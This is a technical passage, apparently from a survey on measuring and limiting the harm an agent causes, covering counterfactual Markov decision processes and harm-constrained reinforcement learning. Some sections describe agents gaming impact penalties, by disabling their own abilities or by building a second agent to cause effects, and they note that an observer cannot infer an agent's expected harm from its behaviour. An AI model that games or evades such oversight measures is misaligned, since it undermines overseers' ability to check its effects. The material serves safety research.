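Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, soften this by letting the verdict depend on which options we compare. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate evaluating an option, which depends on what the agent would go on to do, from selecting which options to compare. Procrastinate ought to decline if we compare single acts, but she ought to accept and write if we compare whole courses of action.

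She can't do both. They reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that she can still do everything she ought to. If she accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that she would accept and then fail to write it, so she would have no duty to decline. The drawback is that she ought to "accept and write" even though it is not the case that she ought to accept. Likewise, the murderer ought to kill nobody over the two days but ought to kill someone today.

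A compromise called securitism counts a later act as an option only if the agent can secure it now, for instance by forming an intention. If a firm resolution today would lead Procrastinate to write the review, she should accept. If no intention she could form today would lead her to write it, she should decline, treating her future conduct as a fact to plan around, as she would someone else's.

Securitism can still excuse vice, and its verdicts can change with time. Jacob Ross describes a case in which the best that Sally can secure now is to kill one person five years from now, although when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. One version of securitism therefore permits the future killing when judged today but forbids it when the time comes. Even so, securitism seems the most useful of these views for an agent that wants to limit harm, because it distinguishes what the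 agent controls now from what it can only predict.

These arguments mostly take it for granted that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for people who think that freedom requires an open future. The harm formula can also handle uncertainty about her later conduct. If the chance that she would write the review is q, accepting has an expected benefit of 5q and an expected harm of 5(1 − q). With harm aversion λ, she should accept only if

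q > (1 + λ) ÷ (2 + λ)

An agent must be more confident that it will follow through the more averse it is to harm. The required confidence is 50 per cent with no harm aversion and 75 per cent at λ = 2.

### Agents that misjudge or restrain themselves

An agent that uses its actual policy as the continuation policy has to predict its own behaviour, and simple planners can get this wrong. Suppose a prize grows by 1 every day until someone collects it, and an agent plans only as far as tomorrow. Each day it plans to collect the prize tomorrow, so it never collects it. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which an agent's later choices depart from its earlier plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls it "an artifact of bad planning", in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. A planning horizon of fixed length that moves forward with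 the agent can cause this problem. A fixed final date does not, and with one the agent in the example would collect the prize on the last day.

An agent that knows about its inconsistency can plan around it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it discounts future rewards inconsistently. The agent could instead restrict what its future self can do. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) warns that an advanced AI might do this, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

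In these cases the agent restrains itself to prevent something it would otherwise do. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a side-effect penalty can even lead an agent to give up actions it would never have taken.

### The two buttons

The cause lies in what such penalties assume about later choices. The basic penalty of Turner and colleagues is, for each auxiliary goal,

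|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

where Q is how well the agent could achieve that goal after the action, assuming it then followed the best policy for it. The agent may have no intention of pursuing the goal. The reachability measures of Krakovna and colleagues rest on a similar assumption, since the reachability of a state depends on the best policy for getting there. Rollouts only postpone the assumption: the agent does nothing for a while and then acts optimally.

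Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red one. The robot earns a reward r the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of p the first time the robot stands on the red button. When the robot is n steps from the red button, that goal has a value of pγⁿ, so a move from n steps away to m steps away has a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

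The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps, passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps from it. A detour takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button before reaching the blue button.

While the robot steadily approaches the red button, the penalties for its moves add up to the difference between the start and the end of that stretch. The same is true while it moves away. The penalty counts gains and losses alike, so the two stretches do not cancel out. If we follow Armstrong in adding the penalties without a discount, the short route has a total penalty of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).

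Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 31 turns, with no downside apart from the penalty. The red button is to the south, so the robot can't reach it for 34 turns, wherever it walks in the meantime. It gets one penalty for the block, p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴), and none for walking to the blue button. The figures below use γ = 0.8, r = 10 and p = 1.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
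|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block south, then short route | 1.68 | 0.21 | 1.47 |

The robot would give up almost 0.4 units of reward to be able to block itself, even though it never wanted to go south. Armstrong worries more generally that time-inconsistent agents can become money pumps, meaning that their surroundings can extract reward from them while they get nothing in return.

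The result depends on the discount factor, a limitation that Armstrong doesn't mention. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.22 for the block and 0.08 for the short route, so the robot would keep its ability to move south.

The starting-state and initial inaction baselines create a similar incentive. Both compare the real robot with one that has stayed 7 steps from the red button, so the real robot can reduce its penalty by making sure it can't reach the button in fewer than 7 turns.

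A measure of harm to people could go wrong in the same way. We can replace the red button with a stranger whom the robot could help, and count only losses in the stranger's prospects. If we assess each step assuming that the robot will do its best for the stranger afterwards, walking up to the stranger raises those prospects and walking past lowers them again. The loss is 0.30 on the short route but only 0.21 if the robot first makes itself unable to help. A robot averse to this kind of harm would have a reason to disable itself before it came near anyone in need.

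### Where the inconsistency comes from

The impact penalty could plausibly be time-inconsistent because it involves optimising over the agent's own actions, or because the stepwise baseline resets at each turn. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong argues for the first cause. In general, the penalty depends on the environment, the set of actions available to the agent, the current state and the baseline state. If it doesn't depend on the set of actions, it is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and, for the stepwise baseline, the previous one. An agent that maximises such a reward has no incentive to constrain its later actions.

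Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for an AI alignment newsletter, replied that Turner and colleagues' penalty already gives a Markovian reward, which typically makes an agent time-consistent. Armstrong's example is an exception only because the model doesn't include the block. If the state includes a variable that records whether the robot can go south, the inconsistency disappears. But the robot's reward then depends on that variable, which intuitively we don't want.

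Armstrong accepts much the same point. One can remove "south" from the robot's set of actions, or put the robot in a state where "south" has the same effect as standing still. The two descriptions are "almost completely isomorphic", but only the first makes the robot formally inconsistent. A reader of the follow-up questioned whether an agent can have "free actions", such as breaking its own legs, if the model's set of actions doesn't include them. That is a reasonable objection to calling the robot inconsistent, but the robot's incentive to break its legs is a problem under either description.

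Turner thought Armstrong had identified a key problem in measuring impact, and agreed that it affects more than one baseline. He added that self-restriction is sometimes welcome. If a task would make an agent better at achieving many other goals, the penalty may lead it to gain narrow, specialised power instead of general power.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that an agent can also evade the stepwise baseline by building a second agent to cause the effects while the first agent does nothing.

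### Fixing the continuation policy in advance

Armstrong's diagnosis suggests fixing the continuation policy beforehand instead of optimising it over the agent's remaining actions. If the robot is assumed to stand still afterwards, walking past the red button doesn't change the auxiliary goal's value, and the robot gains nothing by blocking itself. Chen's charges for AI agents also assume a fixed policy after each action.

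A fixed policy makes harm easier to calculate too. With inaction rollouts, one has to predict only what happens when the agent does nothing, rather than model everything it might do under its actual policy. Using the actual policy also makes the calculation circular while the agent is learning, because the harm of an action then depends on a policy that the agent is still adjusting to reduce harm.

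The agent could still interfere with an action that the fixed default policy relies on. If that policy is to brake for pedestrians, a car could disable its brakes. Hitting someone later would then count as harmless, because the default policy could no longer have prevented it. But disabling the brakes would itself count as harm if the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the collision.

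Assuming a fixed policy causes problems when the agent doesn't follow it. If we assume that Procrastinate keeps her promises, accepting counts as a benefit of 5, and the harm of 10 is counted only when she fails to write the review. By then it may be too late for the student to ask someone else. This is less of a problem for an agent that includes later penalties when it plans, because it can foresee the harm and decline. But a supervisor or insurer who approves one action at a time has a serious problem, since accepting looks beneficial when they have to decide.

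Such a supervisor must either predict whether the agent will follow through or make the assumption true by handing the later steps to someone who will follow the fixed policy. For example, if a clinic reliably does the weekly blood tests that the drug requires, it no longer matters whether the doctor who prescribed it would have remembered them.

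## Working out how things would have gone otherwise

A baseline and a continuation policy together determine the actions in the alternative course of events, but we still have to work out where those actions would have led. This was easy in the antibiotic model because severity was a number, so each day's noise was whatever the equation left unexplained. Most Markov decision processes instead have separate states, such as "stable", "worse" and "dead", so many different noise values could have produced the same observed step.

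### Replaying a record

The calculation goes through the record one step at a time. Suppose that action aₜ in state sₜ led to state sₜ₊₁. This rules out every noise value that would have led anywhere else. Among the values that remain, one works out how often a different state s and action a would have led to each state s′:

P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) = P(f(s, a, Uₜ) = s′ | f(sₜ, aₜ, Uₜ) = sₜ₊₁)

The results form a new process, the counterfactual Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities vary from step to step because each step has its own evidence. To replay a patient's stay under the default policy, one starts from the recorded first state and follows that policy through the new process. The replay matches the record until the default policy takes an action that differs from the recorded one. After that, the replay usually branches into many possible paths, and the harm formula averages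 over them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used the records of 73 patients who had up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of the session. For each patient, they searched for the best course of therapy that changed the themes of at most three sessions. The changes would have made little difference for most patients, but a fifth of all patients would have had outcomes more than 3 per cent better. One patient's outcome would have improved by 9.5 per cent, mainly by replacing some sessions on challenging negative thoughts, around the time the depression was getting worse, with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychologist from the original trial found this advice sensible, though nobody could test it on this patient.

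### The Gumbel-max model

The replay depends on the function f, which the transition probabilities do not determine. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under action a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance under action a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

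We can build f by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal these chances, drawing a random point, and moving to the state whose segment contains it. Suppose the agent took action a and reached state 2. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so a′ would have led to state 3. If we swap the last two segments, a′ would have led to state 4. Both versions reproduce the table, so we cannot distinguish them using any data.

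State 3 is a strange answer, because a′ makes that state less likely than a does and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome can change from the observed state i to another state j only if the new action multiplies the chance of j by more than it multiplies the chance of i. Here the multipliers are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so a′ would have led to state 2 again or to state 4.

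Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition:

Sₜ₊₁ = the state s with the highest value of log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Uₜ,ₛ

Each possible next state has its own random number Uₜ,ₛ, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its assigned probability. A different action changes the logarithms of the states' probabilities but not the random numbers. In the example, the model gives a 77 per cent chance that a′ would also have led to state 2 and a 23 per cent chance that it would have led to state 4.

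The model is popular because it works with any Markov decision process that has discrete states, and needs no further data. A computer can infer the noise by drawing many sets of random numbers and discarding those that don't reproduce the recorded step. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the usefulness of their results depends crucially on this choice of model.

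The choice causes particular problems for measuring harm. Oberst and Sontag prove that when there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, meaning that an action that raises the average chance of a good outcome never turns a good outcome into a bad one. The Gumbel-max model would therefore assign zero harm to the earlier treatment that raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent but kills a tenth of patients who would have lived. An agent that relied on the model would see no difference between this treatment and the one that kills nobody, however averse to harm the agent was.

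### Shared and independent noise

Small differences in the assumed noise can add up over many steps. Suppose a patient needs treatment at each of ten steps. The chosen and default treatments each keep the patient well with probability 0.9 per step, and a single failure is final. With either treatment, the patient has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of being well at the end.

Let w be the chance that, at a given step, both treatments would keep the patient well. If being well at the end is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected harm of the chosen treatment is the chance that the default would have succeeded throughout minus the chance that both would have:

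expected harm = 0.9¹⁰ − w¹⁰

| Noise at each step | w | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: both treatments fail on the same occasions | 0.90 | 0 |
| Independent: each fails regardless of the other | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Opposed: they never fail on the same occasion | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The outcome statistics are identical in all three rows. The expected benefit equals the expected harm in each row, since the two treatments do equally well on average. A harm-averse agent is indifferent between the treatments with shared noise, but chooses the default in the other two rows, even if λ is tiny.

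The right row depends on why the treatments fail. Two brands of the same antibiotic will probably fail against the same resistant bacteria, so shared noise is a good assumption. If one drug fails because of resistance and the other because of an allergy, independent noise may be a better assumption. The Gumbel-max model always gives the first row, because stability implies that two actions with the same outcome probabilities would have had the same outcome.

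Much of reinforcement learning can ignore this problem because it needs only averages. Oberst and Sontag show that replaying every recorded episode under a new policy and averaging the returns gives the new policy's expected return. They use this to break down the difference between two policies by episode, so that doctors can inspect the most striking cases. Every compatible model gives the same total difference, but different models can pick out different patients. Kim and colleagues rely on the same fact when they train agents on edited versions of recorded paths. Any compatible causal model gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the policy, and the choice of model affects only the estimate's variance. Average harm, however, can depend on the choice of model, because gains are left out before the average is taken.

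### Luck that does not carry over

Shared noise assumes that something already present, such as the patient's constitution, would have determined the outcome of either action. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some randomness isn't fixed in advance like this. In a purely nondeterministic model, we can infer from the record only that the same action in the same state at that moment would have had the same result. For any other action or state, we draw a new outcome from the ordinary probabilities. The ten-step example then has an expected harm of 0.23, for the same reason that an inert pill can have positive expected harm in such models.

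Most real cases probably involve both hidden causes and true randomness. Lally and colleagues allow for both by assuming that a hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of a transition by at most Δ. With Δ = 1, there is no hidden cause. With Δ = 2, a treatment that works 90 per cent of the time overall could work for anywhere from 82 to 95 per cent of patients with a particular hidden condition.

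To choose Δ, the researchers hide each recorded variable in turn, measure how much the odds change, and take the largest change. This works if no hidden cause matters more than the most important recorded one. They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, a fifth of whom had diabetes, which was hidden from the method. In ten records of diabetic patients, the cautious policies improved the return by an average of 7.4, on a scale where death scores −10 and discharge 10. The method had predicted 3.4. In ten records of patients without diabetes, the average improvement was 5.0, although the method had predicted a slight loss. The results varied so much between records that these averages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the method is cautious and still useful.

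### When the record stops being informative

As the replay moves away from the recorded path, it depends less and less on the record. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove that, in the Gumbel-max model, this dependence disappears at any step where no state could follow both the recorded state and action and the replayed ones. The counterfactual probabilities for that step are then the ordinary transition probabilities, and the replay is a forecast from that point on. This happens because each possible next state has its own random number, so learning which state came next in the record gives no information about a choice among different states.

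Kazemi and colleagues say that the record influences a step of the replay if at least one next state is possible in both. Requiring this at every step would often leave little except the recorded path, so they require only that the replay can reach an influenced step within k steps. Their algorithm searches backwards for all the states that meet this condition, then removes all other states and any action that might lead to them. It then finds the best policy using the remaining states and actions. Increasing k lets the replay move further from the record, until it can go almost anywhere.

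In one test, an epidemic began with one infected person among ten, and the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Without the constraint, the best policy was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which ended the epidemic in this model. That advice did not require the record. With tighter constraints, the policies still reduced infections while using information from the record about how the disease had spread. The constraint also reduced the problem from 19,355 states to 157 at k = 6.

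In another test, the recorded agent was crossing a four-by-four grid when it fell into a dangerous square at step 3 of 11. No policy improved on the record for k up to 6, but at k = 7 the agent could reach the goal and earn the maximum value. This may be partly because of a rule that counts the last k steps of any record as influenced. The recorded agent was stuck in the dangerous square by then, so those steps contained no information about luck elsewhere on the grid.

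The definition of influence can also miss a complete loss of information. Suppose the patient in the ten-step example dies at step 3, so the rest of the record shows only that the patient stayed dead. On the default treatment, the patient might have been alive at step 4 and could then have either lived or died. The record counts as influencing that step because "dead" is a possible next state for both the dead patient and the living one. But a dead patient is certain to stay dead, so observing this gives no information about the noise.

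The constraint suits advice based on a particular case, but it's less suitable for measuring harm, where the baseline is fixed in advance. If the default policy was to vaccinate on the first day, we can't replace it with a policy that stays closer to the recorded events. We can still use the measure of influence to identify which parts of the baseline course are only forecasts.

The record's loss of influence is also partly due to the Gumbel-max model. In the antibiotic model, each day's noise adds the same number of points to severity, whatever its current level, so the record stays informative no matter how far the replay departs from it.

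### Bounds over all compatible models

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the range of answers across all compatible models instead of choosing one model. In a general representation of these models, each noise value stands for a complete table of where every action would lead from every state, so the models differ only in how likely each table is. Searching over these probabilities directly is feasible only for tiny problems, since a grid of 16 squares with four moves has 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷.

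They prove that the search reduces to short formulas, because the range for each alternative depends only on its own transition probabilities and those of the recorded state and action. Let p be the ordinary probability of what actually happened, and q the ordinary probability of some event under a different action or state. Without further assumptions,

max{0, (q − (1 − p)) ÷ p} ≤ counterfactual probability of the event ≤ min{1, q ÷ p}

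If a patient stayed well on a treatment that works 90 per cent of the time, the chance that an equally good alternative would also have worked is between 89 and 100 per cent. If the treatment failed, an outcome with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that the alternative would have worked could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The bounds are therefore widest after unlikely events, which is unfortunate because people tend to ask about harm when something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

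Wide ranges soon become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, counterfactual monotonicity, says that the outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the replay than it ordinarily is, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. (This is different from the monotonicity in Oberst and Sontag's proof.)

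A toy example shows the reason for the second assumption. From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the record shows a move to state 1. From state 1, the next state is 0 or 2, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose we want the probability that the agent would have moved to state 2 if it had been in state 1 at that moment. Without assumptions, this probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65, which is higher than the usual 0.6 even though state 2 could have occurred in the recorded step and didn't. With both assumptions, the probability is exactly 0.6, because neither state 0 nor state 2 may become more likely than usual.

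Lally and colleagues then find the policy with the best worst-case return over the whole range. They compared these robust policies with Gumbel-max policies in five environments, using 100 recorded paths in each:

| Environment | Mean width of bounds, with assumptions | Mean width, without | Worst-case return, robust policy | Worst-case return, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, predictable moves | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
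| Grid, unpredictable moves | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies were bound to do at least as well in this comparison, since they maximise the worst case by design. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis, where relying on one model could lead to much worse outcomes. When results were averaged over the compatible models, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better, for example on a sepsis record with a catastrophic outcome. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

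The same bounds can give a guaranteed minimum for expected harm. If rewards measure the patient's welfare, and the default policy has a higher expected return than the recorded one even in the worst compatible model, the expected harm is at least that difference. Finding the maximum is harder because it requires searching for the model with the most harm instead of the one with the lowest return.

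However, the two assumptions matter more for harm than you would expect from the table. On average they hardly narrow the bounds, and Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that they aren't too restrictive. But in the ten-step example, the expected harm without them can be anything from 0 to 0.24, and assuming stability alone reduces this range to exactly 0. Someone who used the narrower bounds would report certainty that came entirely from the assumption. The paper's formulas without the assumptions are safer for assessing harm.

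All these bounds take the transition probabilities as known. In later work, Lally and colleagues extend them to cases where data provide only a range for each probability. The new bounds cover every Markov decision process within those ranges and every causal model that fits it. All but one type are as narrow as possible. The method then finds the fewest changes of action that would have achieved a given return in every case. For a sepsis patient, the best estimates might suggest that changing one dose would have been enough, while other estimates that fit the data equally well imply that the patient would have deteriorated anyway, so the method would have to change more than that one dose.

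### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

An agent that plans with a causal model may expect to do a certain amount of harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an outside observer can learn about this expectation from the agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility in an internal causal model, and that this model's outcome statistics are correct for every decision. They define the agent's beliefs as probabilities derived from that model.

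The observer knows the outcome statistics but not the model, like a doctor who has only trial results, so the bounds for a single decision apply. If the default succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the agent's choice 60 per cent, the expected harm is between 0.3 and 0.4. If both succeed 90 per cent of the time, it is between 0 and 0.1. The theorem as printed gives 0.8 to 0.9 for the second case, because its formula bounds the chance that both actions succeed. That can't be right for harm, since the default action compared with itself would then have an expected harm of at least 0.8. The proof's definition of harm is correct, and the bounds given here follow from it.

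If the agent's model treats the noise at each step as independent, its expected harm over ten such steps could be anything from 0 to 0.24. An observer who allows for hidden causes that last through all ten steps must raise the upper limit to 0.35. Two agents could therefore make the same choices and leave the same records, even if one expects to harm nobody and the other expects to harm almost a quarter of its patients.

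An observer could learn more from the agent's behaviour if they knew it followed the harm-averse rule, which caps the expected harm at the average gain divided by λ. In the ten-step example the average gain is zero, so such an agent would choose the non-default treatment only if it expected no harm. But the observer would also have to know λ. Bellot and colleagues, moreover, assume an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility.

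Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes a person's outcome would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. They prove that no behaviour can rule out this belief.

The same uncertainty can make it impossible to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients then start taking another drug that changes their blood pressure. Under one internal model, the first treatment would now succeed 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Under another model that fits all the earlier data equally well, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent, so the AI would choose the second treatment instead. Bellot and colleagues conclude that safety work should also try to design or infer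 the model an AI system uses to make decisions, because watching what the system does is not enough.

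## Training agents to limit the harm they cause

A simulator removes much of the uncertainty about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Because the program generates its own noise, it can return to any moment, change the agent's action and replay the same random events. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use this to train simulated vehicles to do no more damage than they would have done by braking. Li and colleagues train a treatment policy on patient records, which can't be replayed this way, so they have to assume how each patient's possible outcomes are related.

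### Why unavoidable crashes disrupt training

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises reward subject to a safety limit. Let g(s) measure how badly state s breaks the limit, with zero or less meaning safe. For a vehicle, g could be the distance by which it has passed a barrier. Vaskov and colleagues start from the requirement that the worst discounted violation in an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, should average no more than zero:

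E[max γᵗg(sₜ)] ≤ 0

A common way to enforce this is to multiply the violation by a weight w, subtract the result from the return, and raise w until the agent meets the constraint. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusting it automatically means the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But if many episodes begin with the vehicle moving at full speed two metres from a wall, crashes can keep the average violation above zero whatever the agent does. If that happens, w rises without end and training becomes unstable.

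Researchers usually avoid this by starting every episode somewhere safe, such as at a standstill in the middle of the road. The agent then rarely gets close to danger and may behave badly when it does. In some environments, other drivers or a patch of ice can make a crash unavoidable even after a safe start.

In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which, whatever the noise turns out to be, some sequence of actions keeps the agent safe. An agent that starts there and crashes could have avoided the crash, so Vaskov and colleagues want to penalize it heavily. As the agent moves further outside the kernel, its actions affect the outcome less, so the penalty should shrink.

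### A constraint relative to braking

One could get this effect by allowing the agent as much violation, on average, as a default policy would cause from the same starting states. But the agent could then crash from safe starts if it made up for this by crashing less badly from starts where a crash was unavoidable. Comparing the two averages separately at every state the agent visits rules this out, but the agent may still cause accidents on icy roads if it prevents enough of them on dry ones.

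Vaskov and colleagues therefore adapt the harm formula of Richens and colleagues, which keeps the noise fixed and leaves out the gains before averaging:

H(sₜ) = E[max{0, G − max{0, G_D}}]

Here G is the worst discounted violation from sₜ onward in what the agent did, and G_D is the worst if the default policy D had taken over at sₜ with the same noise. (If the record only narrows the noise down, G_D is an average over the values that remain possible.) In an invented case, g is the number of metres by which a car has passed a stop line, and there is no discounting:

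| Braking at once | What the agent did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| stops 4 m before the line | stops 1 m before it | 0 |
| stops 4 m before the line | stops 1 m past it | 1 |
| stops 2 m past the line | stops 5 m past it | 3 |
| stops 2 m past the line | stops 1 m past it | 0 |

The first row shows why the formula has a second maximum. Without that maximum, the agent would have to stay as far from the line as a car that brakes immediately, and it would never make progress.

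The constraint is that the largest discounted harm in an episode must average zero. The maximum suits this formula better than a sum because H compares everything that happens after sₜ, so a sum would count a single crash once for every earlier moment from which braking would have prevented it. A driver also can't escape the penalty by speeding until braking can no longer prevent the crash. The later harm is then zero, but the maximum retains the earlier harm. The drawback is that a second, smaller harm in the same episode adds nothing to the penalty.

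The training procedure repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulator for M steps. The program stores the states, actions, rewards, violations and noise.
2. From each state the agent visited, the program runs the default policy for N steps with the stored noise.
3. A neural network estimates the worst violation the default policy would cause after those N steps. The program then works backwards along the simulated path, from each state s′ to the state s before it, using V̂(s) = max{g(s), γ[κV̂(s′) + (1 − κ)V(s′)]}. V is the network's estimate, V̂ is the improved one, and κ sets how much weight the simulated path gets.
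4. The same calculation on the recorded path gives the agent's own worst violation, and so the harm at each state. A further backward pass finds the largest harm from each state onward.
5. The program makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected, and less likely if they brought more harm than expected, with harm weighted by w. It uses PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.
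6. The program updates the networks and raises w if the agent still does harm.

For the rover described below, M was 24 and N was 5, which amounts to two and a half seconds of simulated braking. A second version of the constraint depends only on whether harm occurred, so it limits the probability of harm instead of its size.

### Tests with a rover and a trailer

The rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. Ground friction varied between runs, and the rover received only a noisy reading of it. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle. In the other task, a truck had to park a trailer whose exact dimensions it couldn't observe, and the default was to brake hard with the wheels held still.

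Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. They could not calculate the true viability kernel, so they used the set of states from which the default policy would stay safe. Half of the rover's starts and 22 per cent of the trailer's lay outside this set, and the success rates below exclude them.

| Constraint used in training | Rover: chance of harm | Rover: reached goal safely | Trailer: chance of harm | Trailer: reached goal safely |
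|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six conventional constraints | 4–10% | 92–97% | 16–23% | 79–92% |
| Average violation compared with default, by size | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Average violation compared with default, by probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Harm, by size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Harm, by probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

A harm constraint performed best in each task, but it was a different one each time. On the rover, limiting the size of harm did no better than some conventional constraints, the best of which had a 4 per cent chance of harm. On the trailer, limiting the probability of harm led to a 17 per cent chance of harm, slightly worse than the 16 per cent under the best conventional constraint. A designer who had to choose a harm constraint before testing could therefore have gained no safety over a conventional one.

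Vaskov and colleagues attribute the trailer result to its violation measure, which included the energy of the impact. When a collision was unavoidable from the start, doing no harm therefore required braking at exactly the maximum. A policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution rarely does that, and the second version penalises braking just below the maximum as much as not braking. The rover could reach zero harm more easily, by steering towards the middle.

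The best-performing rover policy was trained to minimise the chance of harm, so other measures are better evidence that the method works. Its success rate was only one or two percentage points higher than with the best conventional constraint. The results for severity are more impressive. In the trailer task, the policy trained on the size of harm had the fewest and least severe violations of any method. Two conventional policies stayed safe almost as often, but their crashes were worse. The figures come without ranges across training runs, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

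Replaying the default policy added 5 per cent to the training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the trailer. The quality of that policy matters more than the training time it adds. The trained agents sometimes stayed safe where braking, the default, would have failed, at a rate of up to 3 per cent for the rover and 9 per cent for the trailer. An agent that crashed from one of those states would have received no penalty as long as its crash was no worse than the default's, even though better driving could have prevented it.

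### Learning from patient records

Li and colleagues define two measures of harm for patients in state x who receive treatment a instead of a reference treatment a′. The harm rate is the share who do worse, P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x), where Y is the outcome in the same time step. The harm value is the expected harm from the single-decision formula, applied to the same outcome. Their main method penalises the harm rate:

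adjusted outcome = Y(a) − β × harm rate

The records can't show how often a patient who does well on one treatment would have done badly on the other. Li and colleagues fill this gap with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. With normally distributed outcomes and a Gaussian copula, the only missing number is ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes on the two treatments. The harm rate is then

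Φ((r′ − r) ÷ σ), with σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′

where r and r′ are the average outcomes on the treatment and the reference, σₐ and σₐ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a new drug has an average outcome of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the reference drug has an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The records would look the same in every row of this table:

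| Assumed correlation | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.34 |
| 0 | 29% | 0.65 |
| −1 | 34% | 1.15 |

A correlation of 1 means that patients keep the same rank on both drugs, so the patient who does best on one also does best on the other. Since no one can learn the correlation from records, Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several values.

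The harm rate is an odd penalty because, when two drugs have the same average outcome, the formula gives a harm rate of 50 per cent however slightly the individual outcomes differ. With β = 5, a drug practically identical to the reference would lose 2.5 points for differences no patient would notice. The harm value would be close to zero, which makes it the better measure for most purposes.

The algorithm has two stages. In the first, it estimates the average and the spread of outcomes for each treatment and state, calculates the harm rates, and subtracts the penalty from every recorded outcome. In the second, it learns a policy from the adjusted records by fitted Q-iteration:

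1. Begin with a value function Q that is zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, add the adjusted outcome to γ times the highest value that Q gives to any treatment in the next state.
3. Fit a new Q to these totals.
4. Repeat for K rounds, then choose the treatment with the highest Q in each state.

The first stage changes only the data, so one can combine it with other algorithms that learn from records.

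### What the bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the gap in expected return between the learned policy and the best policy for the adjusted outcomes. The bound is the sum of the error in the estimated harm rates, the error from fitting Q to limited data, and an error from the arbitrary starting point that shrinks as γ^K. A long horizon magnifies all three. At γ = 0.9, the formula multiplies the harm-rate error by at least 400. The printed harm-rate term also omits the penalty β, although setting β to 5 multiplies any error in the harm rate by 5.

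From this they derive a bound on harm:

|harm of learned policy − harm of best policy| ≤ C × (regret bound)^(α/(α+1))

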